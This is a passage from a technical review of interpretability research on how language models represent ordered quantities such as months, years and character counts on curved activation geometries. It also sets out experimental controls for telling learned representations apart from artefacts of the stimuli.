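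On the other reading, the circle is a learned representation of time that the model can use. The statistics have this form because the time of year influences what people write, so tracking it should help a model predict text. The shape is also useful because, as Modell and colleagues point out, each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input. If years lay on a straight line, a weighted sum could only rise or fall steadily along it, but on a curve with several bends it can also peak in the middle of the century. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" lie between Monday and Tuesday on the circle, as they should if position represents time, although word counts could also produce that arrangement.

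The two interpretations answer partly different questions. Word statistics can explain where a circle came from, but later layers may still use it. Karkada and colleagues present their theory as half of a larger programme; the other half is to find out how models compute with these shapes.

### Adding six months to August

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues ran a causal intervention on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Mistral solves 125 of the 144 month problems and Llama solves 143, and both solve about 60% of the weekday problems. The team trained a probe to find a circle in the first five principal components at the token for the starting day or month. They then moved the activation to the position of a different day or month on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. If the model's answer followed the new day or month,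 that would suggest the circle carries information the model needs.

In the early layers, the intervention changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. In layer 8 of Mistral, it made the answer for the new weekday about 13 times as likely as the original answer, on average. The ratio was still about 7.5 when the team used the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found, which didn't come from these problems. This matters to the dispute because it links a circle that the model has in general to its behaviour on a particular task.

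The intervention shows that two coordinates are enough to determine which day the model starts from, but not that the model adds days by moving around the circle. Engels and colleagues also placed activations at other points inside and outside the circle and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle. They take this as a sign that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. But the answer would also depend on the angle if the model picked the nearest of seven points evenly spaced around a circle, since that divides the plane into seven wedges.

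In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) followed the calculation further in Llama-3.1-8B. They found that to get the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six steps around the circle from August directly to February.

Their most direct evidence comes from copying part of the activation at the last token of a month problem into an ordinary sum such as "a+b=". They found this part by searching for directions that carry the answer. After the copy from "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never answered with a month. Over all month problems, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both lead to September and would be the same point on a twelve-month circle.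 Copying from an ordinary sum into a month problem also worked, and the activation from 6 + 8 made the model answer February.

The addition takes place in layer 18. Just before that layer's feed-forward part, the researchers could change the starting month or the number of months separately, with over 95% success. Just after it, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. In that part of the layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the addition. The same neurons serve months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Accuracy on plain addition fell from 95% to 24% when the researchers switched them off.

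These neurons use circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and other numbers that suit decimal arithmetic. On the circle with period 10, for example, 14 lies at the same point as 4. The researchers trained probes for these circles on plain addition, then used the probes to change the answers to month, weekday and hour problems. The changes they made had to be ten times the normal size of the signal, so other information probably also contributes to the answer.

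Llama-3.1-8B has the familiar circle of months at the starting month's token in every layer the team examined. At the last token, where the addition happens, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. They searched only the first five principal components, so they could have missed a weaker circle. The late circle may come from word statistics, because an activation that is about to produce "February" has to resemble the output vector for that word, and output vectors probably have the same geometry as other word embeddings. Wurgaft and colleagues steered weekday and month answers after layer 28, and therefore worked with a circle that appears after the addition.

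The interventions by Engels and colleagues are compatible with this account. Later layers could read the month from the circle at the word "August" and convert it into the number 8. Their stronger claim, that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, doesn't hold for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. It remains open for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, where nobody has traced the sum in the same detail.

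| Model | Circle of months | Evidence that the model uses it for month sums |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | yes | none; the model performs no calculation |
| GPT-2 | yes | none; answers are no better than guessing |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | yes | it can tell the model which month to start from |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | the sum itself uses ordinary numbers |

Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, and they didn't examine how the model turns 14 into February, the step where a twelve-month circle would be most useful. A model might use the circle more directly to count backwards or to compute how far apart two months are. Even a model that never adds months could use the circle to predict seasonal words, and GPT-2 might do so despite failing at month sums.

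The curve of years has less causal support, because Engels and colleagues intervened only on weekdays and months. They mention earlier work by Hanna and colleagues on a U-shaped curve for the numbers from 0 to 100 in GPT-2, but that curve did not affect the model's answers. For years, the by-product reading therefore explains what researchers have observed in GPT-2 and Gemma, except for the stretched spacing of recent years. The claim that these models use the curve still needs to be tested.

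## Character count in fixed-width text

Researchers have tied at least one such curve to a mechanism. In a study published in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a curve for the number of characters in a line of text and worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's own model, uses it to determine when to start a new line.

### The task and the text

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a new line starts whenever the next word wouldn't fit. A model that learns to predict such text also has to predict the line breaks. In the main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, and "aluminum" with the space before it would bring the line to 51, so the model predicts a line break. In a version about tin, adding "tin" brings the line only to 46 characters,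 so the model predicts that word instead.

The model has to infer the line width from earlier lines, since it isn't given in the prompt. It also has to count the characters in the current line, since tokens don't come with their lengths, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from varied prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. Each line ends at the last word boundary that keeps it within the width. By the third line, the model assigned a high probability to the correct breaks at every width.

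Rewrapping puts line breaks at arbitrary places in a sentence, so a count of 40 can fall on any word, early or late in the document. This separates character count from subject matter, grammar and token position in the whole text. It is less effective at separating count from line width, because a line can't hold more characters than its width. The table gives the averages to expect if every width contributes the same amount of text. The last column shows the characters left in a sweep that uses only width 150.

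| Character count | Average line width | Average characters left | Characters left, single width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 46 | 140 |
| 40 | 82 | 42 | 110 |
| 50 | 90 | 40 | 100 |
| 100 | 123 | 23 | 50 |
| 140 | 145 | 5 | 10 |

If every line has the same width, the character count determines the number of characters left, because the two add up to that width. With 28 widths, the number of characters left hardly changes over the first 50 characters, but at high counts the line is always near its end.

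The design also leaves character count closely correlated with the number of tokens since the last line break. Tokens average about 4.5 characters. If their lengths varied independently with a standard deviation of 2.5 characters, the number of tokens would account for about 95% of the variation in character count. A model that only counted tokens could therefore appear to count characters.

These correlations make it easy to choose the wrong label. The team did so in early probes that mixed token position with line width. They hadn't yet separated the width from the character count, and they didn't expect the model to represent the width only at line breaks. They found the right quantities with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, whose features responded separately to each one.

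### A smooth curve and an accurate probe

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance in these averages. The curve they form resembles a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three. A linear probe after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985.

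Six components would hold only 4% of the variance if the 150 means were unstructured, so a share of 95% clearly indicates structure. That structure could come from little more than similarity between neighbouring counts, since the first six components of a long random walk hold 91%. Tokens a few characters apart in the same line are likely to be similar anyway.

The probe has a similar weakness, because counting tokens could give an R² of about 0.95. The probe scores higher than that, which suggests that the activations contain some information about token length. The 150 classifiers, one for each count, were typically wrong by 5 characters, while token counting would be wrong by about 8 under the same assumptions. Even so, the probe shows only that the information is present. Gurnee and colleagues add that its success doesn't mean the model represents the count along a straight line.

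Ten crosscoder features together cover the curve, each responding to its own range of counts, and the ranges widen as the count rises. The team could rebuild the curve closely from these ten features. The crosscoder also has more specialised features. Of three that respond at roughly 20 to 45 characters, one is active at all line widths, one responds more strongly to wide lines, and one responds more strongly to lines that are nearly full. A class mean averages over these differences, so the plotted curve looks less dependent on line width than the activations are.

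### Removing and replacing the count

The first causal intervention removed the leading components of the class means from the activations in one early layer. The model's predictions got much worse when the next token was a line break and changed little otherwise. The control, removing random directions, is as weak here as it was for the word grids. The contrast between line breaks and other tokens is more convincing, because general damage to the activations should have harmed the prediction of ordinary words too.

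The removal doesn't show which quantity in those directions matters. For a more specific test, the team changed the count in the aluminum example. They subtracted the class mean for the actual count, 42, and added the mean for another count c:

new activation = old activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

They did this in three adjacent early layers at the last two tokens, with the two counts six characters apart. Replacing only the part within the six components was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

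The averages came from all kinds of sentences at many widths, so the test extends beyond the sentence in which the change was made. Bhalla and colleagues had steered temperatures only within the template that produced their curve. The output is also more informative because a line break depends on how the count compares with another quantity, whereas a model could name a temperature from 150 unrelated labels.

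However, the mean for 50 characters comes from lines with more tokens and a larger average width than the mean for 30. The extra width shouldn't cause a line break, since a wider line has more room. The number of characters left also explains little, because it averages 43 at a count of 30 and 40 at a count of 50. The number of tokens could still explain the result of this experiment. The team also describes the replacement for only one prompt, which limits the evidence further.

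### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the line width at the line-break tokens, on a second curve. An attention head can compare the two through the dot product of its query and key, as a simplified version with circles shows. Suppose that the query has a count i at the angle ωi, and that the key has a width k at the angle ωk. Their dot product is

cos(ω(k − i)),

which is largest when the line is exactly full. If the head's weights rotate the count by a further angle ωε, the dot product becomes

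cos(ω(k − i − ε)),

which is largest when ε characters are left. As long as the whole range fits into one turn, the same rotation works for every width.

If the two numbers were represented on a straight line through the origin, the head could only scale and multiply them. The product i · k grows with both and has no peak near the end of the line of text, so the curve is useful in this task. One straight direction was enough for the number comparisons that Hindupur and colleagues studied, but the model didn't have to detect a particular difference there.

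Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way and call them boundary heads. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, reached when they are equal. After one boundary head's query and key weights are applied, the similarity is close to 1 and peaks when the width is slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

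This is much stronger evidence than the curve. Similar stimuli could have produced both curves, but they wouldn't explain why the trained weights align the curves with an offset that suits the task. The researchers read this alignment from the weights instead of fitting it as they would fit a probe.

One boundary head can't distinguish every number of characters left in the line, because its output is about the same for 5 as for 17. Other heads use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes the whole range. The average activations for each number of characters left lie on a curve, mostly within a plane that contains 92% of the variance. Here too, removing the plane mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks. Replacing one average with another changed the prediction in the aluminum example.

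Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a random true line break above a random ordinary token 91% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### From tokens to characters

The heads that build the count also help distinguish the number of characters from the number of tokens. One head in the first layer attends only to the last line break for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the latest four to eight tokens. Once it no longer attends to the line break, its output corresponds to a count of about 40 characters, or eight tokens of five characters each. The output shifts toward a lower count if the tokens are short and a higher count if they are long.

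Other heads do the same with different starting points, and the second layer refines the result. The model therefore uses the number of tokens as a rough first estimate and corrects it for token length, which makes the result a character count. This correction is visible in the weights, even though the number of tokens and the number of characters are almost inseparable in the stimuli.

### Character sequences that mislead the count

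Some attention heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. If the model counts characters from the last line break, a sequence that draws these heads away from it should disrupt where the model breaks lines. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such a sequence in other kinds of text. In records of changes to source code, "@@" separates line numbers from the code that follows, so it can make sense to start counting there. In these records, some of the heads attended to "@@".

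The team then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The same heads now also attended to the inserted characters, and the model no longer predicted the line break as before. The effect also appeared when the team asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, regardless of the order of the options.

The researchers inserted 180 two-character sequences into the prompt to test whether any odd insertion would disrupt the line-break prediction. The line break had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt and remained the top prediction after most insertions. A few sequences, such as "@@" and ">>", strongly disrupted the prediction, and most of these looked like code or separators. Sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads generally had a larger effect.

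The experiment tests the mechanism on text where the true count hasn't changed. A curve of class means gives no reason to expect "@@" to matter more than another pair of characters. But code-like symbols may also suggest a change of document type, and source code has less regular line breaks than wrapped prose. Measuring the count with the existing probes after each insertion would help distinguish this explanation from a miscount.

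### Why the curve ripples

The class means for nearby character counts are similar, those for counts further apart have negative cosine similarity, and those for counts further apart still have positive similarity again. Gurnee and colleagues call this alternation ringing, and they call the corresponding twists in the count curve ripples. They show that both appear without any counting, so neither on its own implies a special counting code.

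The first demonstration starts with 150 vectors arranged in a ring. In 150 dimensions, each vector can be similar to its close neighbours and at right angles to all the others. The demonstration then keeps only the five leading eigenvectors of the similarity matrix, which gives the best five-dimensional approximation.

Because similarity depends only on distance around the ring, these eigenvectors are one constant and the sine and cosine waves with one and two cycles. If each vector resembles only very close neighbours, the five eigenvalues are nearly equal. The cosine similarity at an angle θ around the ring is then approximately

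(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5.

| Distance around the ring | Similarity in 150 dimensions | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 72° | 0 | 0 |
| 105° | 0 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.20 |

The similarity falls below zero and then rises again because two waves can't reproduce a narrow peak surrounded by zeros. Opposite points on the ring were at right angles before the reduction, so the positive value on the far side isn't evidence of a relation between them.

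The second demonstration replaces the calculation with a physical simulation. One hundred points move on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracts the six points on either side of it in the sequence and repels the rest. The points settle into a rippled curve, and their similarities show two extra bands on each side of the main one. Attracting fewer neighbours or allowing more dimensions makes the ripples stronger. In three dimensions, the curve looks like the seam of a baseball and resembles the curves that Modell and colleagues found for dates and years.

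Gurnee and colleagues see rippled curves as a good compromise because they keep many counts distinct without using many dimensions or very long vectors. That may explain why training would produce them. But the compromise is equally good for any set of points in which neighbours should be similar, whatever the points represent. GPT-2's position embeddings and Haiku's representations of table rows and columns also ripple.

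The boundary heads need a more specific property, which is that a linear map can move every point along the curve by the same amount. Curves from the physical simulation generally don't allow such a map. The curve from the five waves does, because a shift along a sine wave is a rotation, so even this property can come from a similarity kernel that depends only on distance. The variable is real, but the evidence that Haiku uses the count comes from what its weights do with the curve and from the interventions, and the ripples add very little to it.

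### Other models

All of these findings come from one laboratory's study of one closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outside researchers can't examine its weights or activations, but they have looked for the same representation in open models.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found ordered curves in models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. Three components explained 94% to 98% of the variance in these models' class means. The measures didn't always agree. In Gemma 3 4B, three components explained 98% of the variance, the highest share of any model, but a linear probe reached an R² of only 0.49. GPT-2 had the weakest probe result, an R² of 0.36, and the models in its family predicted at most 20% of the line breaks.

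The T-Tech study is correlational and uses only lines of 150 characters, so it can't separate the character count from the number of characters left in the line. T-Tech also fitted a rotation to the curves of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and found that one full turn takes about 155 characters in each. T-Tech points out that this matches the line length, but the match may come from the range of counts tested, because the slow waves that PCA returns stretch to fit whatever range the researcher chooses.

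In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the same turn of about 155 characters in Llama-3.1-8B. When they extended the counts to 300, the curve didn't make a second turn in the same three dimensions. An ideal helix captured 69% of the variance of the activations in these dimensions for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. They had fitted the dimensions to the shorter range, so a second turn could exist in other dimensions. There is still no good evidence that 155 is a fixed period in the model.

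Todd and colleagues independently repeated one of the causal tests. They removed the three leading components of the class means in layer 5 of Llama and measured how far its line breaks fell from the correct position. At a width of 150 characters, the average error rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. Removing the three directions of their fitted helix also had little effect for lines of up to 150 characters. The model relies on something in the leading components that the fitted helix doesn't capture.

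They then trained small additions to the model's early layers in several ways. In most versions, they trained the additions only to match a target for the activations in layer 5, without training on where the line breaks should go.

| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Correct line breaks | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix, along fitted probes | 7.3 |
| Plain count, along one probe | 7.9 |
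| Ideal helix, in three random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix, in the leading three components | 13.2 |

Training on the helix helped, which Todd and colleagues take as support for the account of how models count characters. But a target with no curve did nearly as well. Most of the improvement seems to come from making the count more accurate, and the exact shape adds little. The improved helix also wasn't enough by itself, since copying its three coordinates from the trained model into the original one only reduced the error from 13.5 to 12.9.

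The comparison between two curves also appears in an open model, though on a different task and in a study that shares two authors with the original. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct several random strings of equal length and tested when it predicted the next string would end. The model stores the length at the closing marks of the earlier strings. In two of three relevant heads, the query for the current position best matches the key for the same length. The third is somewhat offset, and the similarities again show ringing.

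Dunefsky and colleagues also copied the activations at the closing marks from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters into prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50. The model then usually predicted that the next string would end near the shorter length. Random strings have no grammar or subject to indicate where they end, so the model must be using the stored length. None of these three studies reports a test of the misleading character sequences, so the evidence for that result still comes only from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

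## Stimulus designs and controls that separate stimulus structure from representation

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku differs from the earlier cases because the network computes it. Gurnee and colleagues found that no single attention head has a large enough output to produce the whole curve, so many heads each contribute a part. The plot of class means does not show these contributions. To test whether another network's curve reflects a computed variable, a researcher has to identify what else could make neighbouring activations similar and change the stimuli to remove that cause.

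### Why neighbours resemble each other

| Source of the similarity | Earlier case | Change that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring stimuli share content | the five overlapping stimuli | symbols or wording that neighbours don't share |
| Neighbouring tokens share a prefix | running averages in a text | the same values in unrelated texts |
| Neighbouring trials share noise or carry-over | brain scans in a fixed order | new orders, with new measurements |
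| Neighbouring words have similar statistics in the training text | months and years | an arbitrary order that the prompt assigns |
| The network computes the quantity | character count | none; the researcher changes the quantity and checks the output |

Several of these sources usually operate together. In the temperature template of Bhalla and colleagues, 70 and 71 are similar as numerals, occur in similar texts, and may also be close on a scale that the model computes. Putting the sentence into a new document removes a shared prefix but keeps the numerals, so each source needs a separate change to the stimuli.

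Giving familiar words a new order helps control for training statistics. *Context Is King* (2026) did this with the days of the week. In the upper layers of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the similarities between the days followed the new order, with a score of 0.86, while their match with the usual order fell to zero. Training text can't have produced this order, because the researchers invented it. But if a prompt lists the days in the new order, neighbouring days also share context, and only a prompt that gives the order in scattered pairs would remove that influence. The models could not reliably use the new order. When they had to answer directly, even the stronger ones became much less accurate at counting two or more steps along it, although they counted along the usual week almost perfectly.

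### Why shuffling the rows changes nothing

Shuffling the stimuli is an uninformative control when the researcher ran each prompt separately, because PCA doesn't depend on the order of the activations. PCA computes its components from the matrix XᵀX, where each row of X is one activation. This matrix is a sum with one term per row, so shuffling the rows leaves the components and each prompt's scores unchanged.

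Changing the order of the prompts does not change a language model's activations, because the model processes each prompt independently. In a brain scan, however, noise is correlated across successive trials and responses carry over from one trial to the next, so a new order produces different data.

Shuffling the labels after computing the class means changes only the colours of the points. Shuffling them before averaging mixes activations from the whole sweep into each mean, so the curve collapses towards a single point. This collapse shows that the activations depend on the label, but the activations for the five overlapping stimuli also depend on it, even though those stimuli contain no variable for order.

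*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) replaces each token's activation with a random vector and trains the same probe on these vectors. Subtracting the probe's score on the random vectors from its score on the real activations removes the part that came from fitting the labels. But the random vectors for neighbouring tokens are unrelated, so this control removes input similarity along with all other structure, and it can't show whether a curve came from input similarity or from something else.

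*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) includes two further controls. One shuffles the order of the layers before computing the length and curvature of an activation's path through the network. This changes both measures because they depend on order, but it would not change a PCA plot of the same points. The other repeats the plots with UMAP and t-SNE, two non-linear mapping methods. Both also put similar points close together, so their agreement with PCA doesn't rule out that a curve comes from similar inputs.

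Reordering the stimuli is informative if the network then produces new activations. Suppose one prompt lists temperatures from 40 to 80 degrees. The activation at 60 then depends on a prefix that ends in 59, and neighbouring temperatures have almost the same prefix. The researcher can shuffle the list many times, run the model on each version, and average the activations for each temperature. If the curve disappears, it depended on the order of the list, but if it remains, it comes from the numerals or from what the model has learned about them.

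### A crossed design with numbers

Suppose that an activation is the sum of one part that depends on the sweep value v and another that depends on the position p:

activation = a(v) + b(p).

Suppose also that the network doesn't distinguish the five values at all, so a(v) is the same vector a for each. The positions lie on an arch in two dimensions:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
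| First coordinate of b | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second coordinate of b | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |

If value 1 always occurs at position 1, value 2 at position 2 and so on, the class mean for value v is a + b(v). The five means form a perfect arch, with 74% of the variance in the first component and 26% in the second. A researcher who labels the points by value would see an orderly curve even though the network does not encode value.

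In the crossed design, each value occurs equally often at each position, so the class mean for every value is a plus the average of b over all five positions. That average is zero, so all five means equal a. In real activations, noise makes the means differ slightly, and the differences shrink as the researcher adds prompts.

Near-balance isn't enough. Suppose that each value occurs at its own position in 60% of the prompts and at each of the other four in 10%. Its class mean is then

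a + 0.6 b(v) + 0.1 × (the sum of the other four positions).

Because all five positions sum to zero, the other four sum to −b(v), and the mean is a + 0.5 b(v). The arch is half the size but has the same shape and variance shares. Plotting software usually scales the axes to fit the data, so the two plots would look identical. The researcher therefore has to report how far apart the means are. Shuffling the labels before averaging shows how far apart the means would be by chance.

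Crossing value with position removes only the position effect, b. Any effect of a number's digits on the activation is part of a(v) and remains in full. The sum a(v) + b is also a simplification, since attention can make the effect of a value depend on where it occurs. In that case the class means describe an average over positions, and separate plots for each position are also needed to see whether the curve appears at all of them.

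### When full crossing is impossible

Some stimulus properties can't vary independently. In a picture of dots, the total area equals the number of dots times their average area, so no set of pictures can hold both total and average area constant while the number changes. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) describes three sets of pictures that an earlier team led by Nasr used to handle this. One had dots of random size and spacing, one kept total area and density constant, and one used different shapes inside an outline of constant area. Each set leaves some visual cue that changes with number, but a response that is the same in all three is unlikely to depend on any one of those cues.

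The simplest control for numerals is to narrow the range. All numbers from 10 to 99 have two digits, so digit count can't explain a curve within that range. Spelling the numbers out also helps because it changes which neighbours look alike.

Another option is to include the nuisance variables in a statistical model. *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019) used separate terms for number, size and spacing to explain how 144 networks compared pictures of dots. Number mattered most, but size and spacing also biased the answers. In a similar analysis of numerals, Cacioli found that log N explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances beyond what digit count explained, while digit count explained 8% to 15% beyond log N. Such estimates become unreliable when two variables are almost perfectly correlated, because few stimuli separate them.

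A researcher can also try to remove the effect of input similarity after recording the activations. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) uses a regression to predict the similarities between a network's activations from the similarities between the inputs, then subtracts the prediction. The correction works better in shallow layers than in deep ones, where input similarity may no longer contribute a separate term to subtract. Using the previous layer in place of the input helped in deep layers. This method has the same weakness as the distance corrections for gene maps.

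Padding a prompt to equalise lengths can introduce new confounds. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) gave language models the same numbers in several formats. Within one format, a table with fixed-width entries, the token count stayed constant. Adding irrelevant text changed the context, the position of the numbers and the prompt length together, so the study treats it as a combined change and not as a test of length.

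### Irrelevant slots and held-out templates

A matched sweep, such as the bus-number sentence, uses the same values in a context where they mean something else. Similarly, the tool-calling study used the same list of tools with different requests. If only the temperature sentence produces the curve, the numerals alone aren't enough to explain it. However, words such as "degrees" may just make the model pass on more information about the number.

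An irrelevant sweep used as a control must closely resemble the original. Cacioli compared his 26 numbers with 26 nouns of similar frequency. The number activations showed an ordered gradient. Distances between the nouns correlated with their meanings at 0.41 to 0.66, but with their frequency at only 0.04 to 0.17, so word frequency is an unlikely cause of the number curve. But the nouns have no natural order and share no digits, so the control can't test whether similarities in how the numerals are written would produce a curve.

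The words around a stimulus also need a matched control. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examined whether asking a model to judge a statement changes the direction that separates true statements from false ones in its activations. Two other prefixes of the same token length also changed the direction in most layers, though less than the instruction did. Without these controls, a researcher would have attributed the whole change to the instruction.

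Templates can have a large effect on similarity. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) averaged the distances between prompts across several models and compared them with distances in meaning, measured by a separate text encoder. In a set of prompts where each type of fact had its own template, the two kinds of distance had a correlation of 0.44, which fell to 0.23 after correcting for surface wording. The model distances correlated more strongly with surface wording, at 0.61, which fell only to 0.52 after correcting for meaning.

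Holding out one of several templates shows whether a curve is specific to its sentence. The researcher fits the principal components to four templates, then projects the class means from the fifth onto the same components. Refitting PCA to the fifth template would be a weaker test, because it could find another arch in different directions. If the held-out means fall where the same values fall for the other four, the templates share a code for the values. The templates also share the numerals, so this result doesn't show that the code is for temperature.

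Two studies are good sources of varied sentences. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) crosses the numbers 1 to 9, written as digits and as words, with several tasks, and uses five sentences for each task. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) adds sentences from Wikipedia and scrambled ones such as "Museum remained eight in the tower building for."

Task sentences can reintroduce the overlap between neighbouring stimuli that they are meant to remove. In "Before two comes one", the word before the verb changes with the answer, so the activation at "one" can contain a trace of "two". Likewise, the activation at "two" in "Before three comes two" can contain a trace of "three". Activations for neighbouring numbers then share content, as the five overlapping stimuli do. The scrambled sentences avoid this because nothing else in them depends on the number.

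### Input embeddings and untrained networks

If the inputs already lie on a curve, a network can pass that curve on without having learned anything, because random weights preserve similarity. Let W be a matrix with independent random entries of mean zero and variance 1/m, where m is the number of outputs. For any two inputs x and y, the dot product of Wx and Wy equals, on average, the dot product of x and y. With thousands of outputs, it is close to that average in any single network, so the PCA plot hardly changes.

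Adding a non-linear step makes only a modest difference. Many networks set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU. For two inputs of equal length at an angle θ, the similarity after a wide random layer with ReLU is

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

In the example of the five overlapping stimuli, the arch survives a random, untrained layer. The layer raises the cosine similarity of neighbours from 0.5 to 0.61 and that of all other pairs from 0 to 0.32. The 0.32 is a constant that all pairs share, and centring removes it. The first component still places the stimuli in the proportions 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, and the first two components hold 75% of the variance, compared with 80% before the layer.

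*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* predicts that an untrained model will show no structured geometry. The calculation gives a reason to doubt this, and so does *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which reports a search for interpretable features in three trained language models and in versions of them with random weights. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and the random ones 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similar input embeddings passing through random projections.

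How much of the network to randomise depends on what the control is meant to test. In a fully random model that treats 70 and 71 as single tokens, the two embeddings are unrelated, so a curve is unlikely even if the trained embeddings already form one. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the transformer's layers. This variant is more useful for a temperature sweep because it shows what the learned embeddings could produce without any learned computation.

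The baseline also has to use the right token. The temperature template always ends in "outside", so the input embedding of that word is the same for every temperature and can't show a curve. The researcher should analyse the embeddings of the numerals, then check how much of their arrangement reaches "outside" through random attention.

Random networks with the same architecture also resemble each other. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measured how much pairs of language models overlap in which inputs they represent as close together. The overlap was 0.4 to 0.8 between random models from the same family, about 0.35 between random models from different families, and 0.2 to 0.4 between trained and random models. The untrained baseline should therefore have the same architecture as the trained model, and several random versions are better than one.

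When the input itself can vary smoothly, it makes sense to report how the activations differ from the input. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measures how sharply a network's activations bend from one video frame to the next, and reports this relative to the bending of the raw pixels. This shows what the network added to or removed from the video's own structure.

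Nasr's team reported that 9.6% of the units in one layer of an object-recognition network responded selectively to the number of dots, with response curves like those of neurons in monkeys. Zhang and Wu overturned the published interpretation of this result with an untrained baseline. They gave the same 336 pictures to a network with random weights, and 12.8% of its units met the same definition of selectivity. The network also produced monkey-like response curves.

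Zhang and Wu also tested the trained network with more pictures for each combination of number and picture set. The share of selective units fell to about 2% with 20 pictures instead of seven, and to zero with 80. They conclude that the network has no sense of number. The fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because a unit counted as selective only if it showed no significant difference between the three picture sets. With enough data, even a tiny difference becomes significant and disqualifies the unit.

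However, in a network that Zhang and Wu trained to count dots, about 60% of the units still met the definition with 100 pictures. Even this network's performance depended on its stimuli, with accuracy falling from 95.6% to 64.2% when the sizes of the dots varied by 50% more than in training.

If a network with random weights has the same curve, training isn't needed to produce it. If only the trained network has the curve, the architecture and the input aren't enough to produce it, but the curve could still come from word statistics learned in training rather than from a variable that the network uses.

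### Changing the range

An arch that comes from fading similarity turns near the middle of the range the researcher chose. If the sweep runs from 0 to 100, the second component turns near 50. If the researcher drops the values below 40 and repeats the PCA, it turns near 70. When each prompt is run separately, this test needs no new data, because the activation for 70 is the same in both analyses and only the components change. A turning point that moves with the range is therefore a product of the analysis. The apparent period of 155 characters in fixed-width text may be another such product.

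A real landmark is a property of the activations and stays at the same value when the stimulus range changes. For temperature, it could be a large step in the activations between 31 and 33 degrees Fahrenheit, around the freezing point of water. The researcher can look for such a step in the distances between neighbouring class means, which don't depend on PCA or on the range.

The middle of the range can coincide with a meaningful value. Suppose a sweep runs from 10 to 99 degrees Fahrenheit, with values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and similarity also fades with distance on that scale. The arch then turns at √(10 × 99), or 31.5 degrees, half a degree from the freezing point. A researcher could easily conclude that the model organises temperatures around freezing. If the sweep starts at 20 degrees instead, the turn moves to 44.5 degrees.

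A landmark that stays at the same value when the range changes may still be unrelated to the meaning of the quantity. The jump at 100 in GPT-J would appear in any range that includes 100, but it reflects the third digit. The matched sweep can distinguish effects of digit count from effects of meaning, because a bus number also gains a digit at 100 but has no freezing point.

### Natural text and single activations

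Natural text has no template, and values occur in it in no particular order, at all positions and among unrelated words. But the researcher can't control what else tends to accompany a value. Temperatures of 20 degrees probably occur more often near "snow" and "coat", so the class means could form a curve because the topics change gradually with temperature. A curve in both natural text and scrambled sentences would be more convincing than a curve in either, because neither the wording of one template nor the topic could explain both.

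Features that respond in several sweeps can be more general than the label suggests. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* found four features in Gemma-2-2B that ranked among the most informative for more than one label. All four responded mainly to the value 0, so they probably mark the beginning of a structure rather than a position on a scale.

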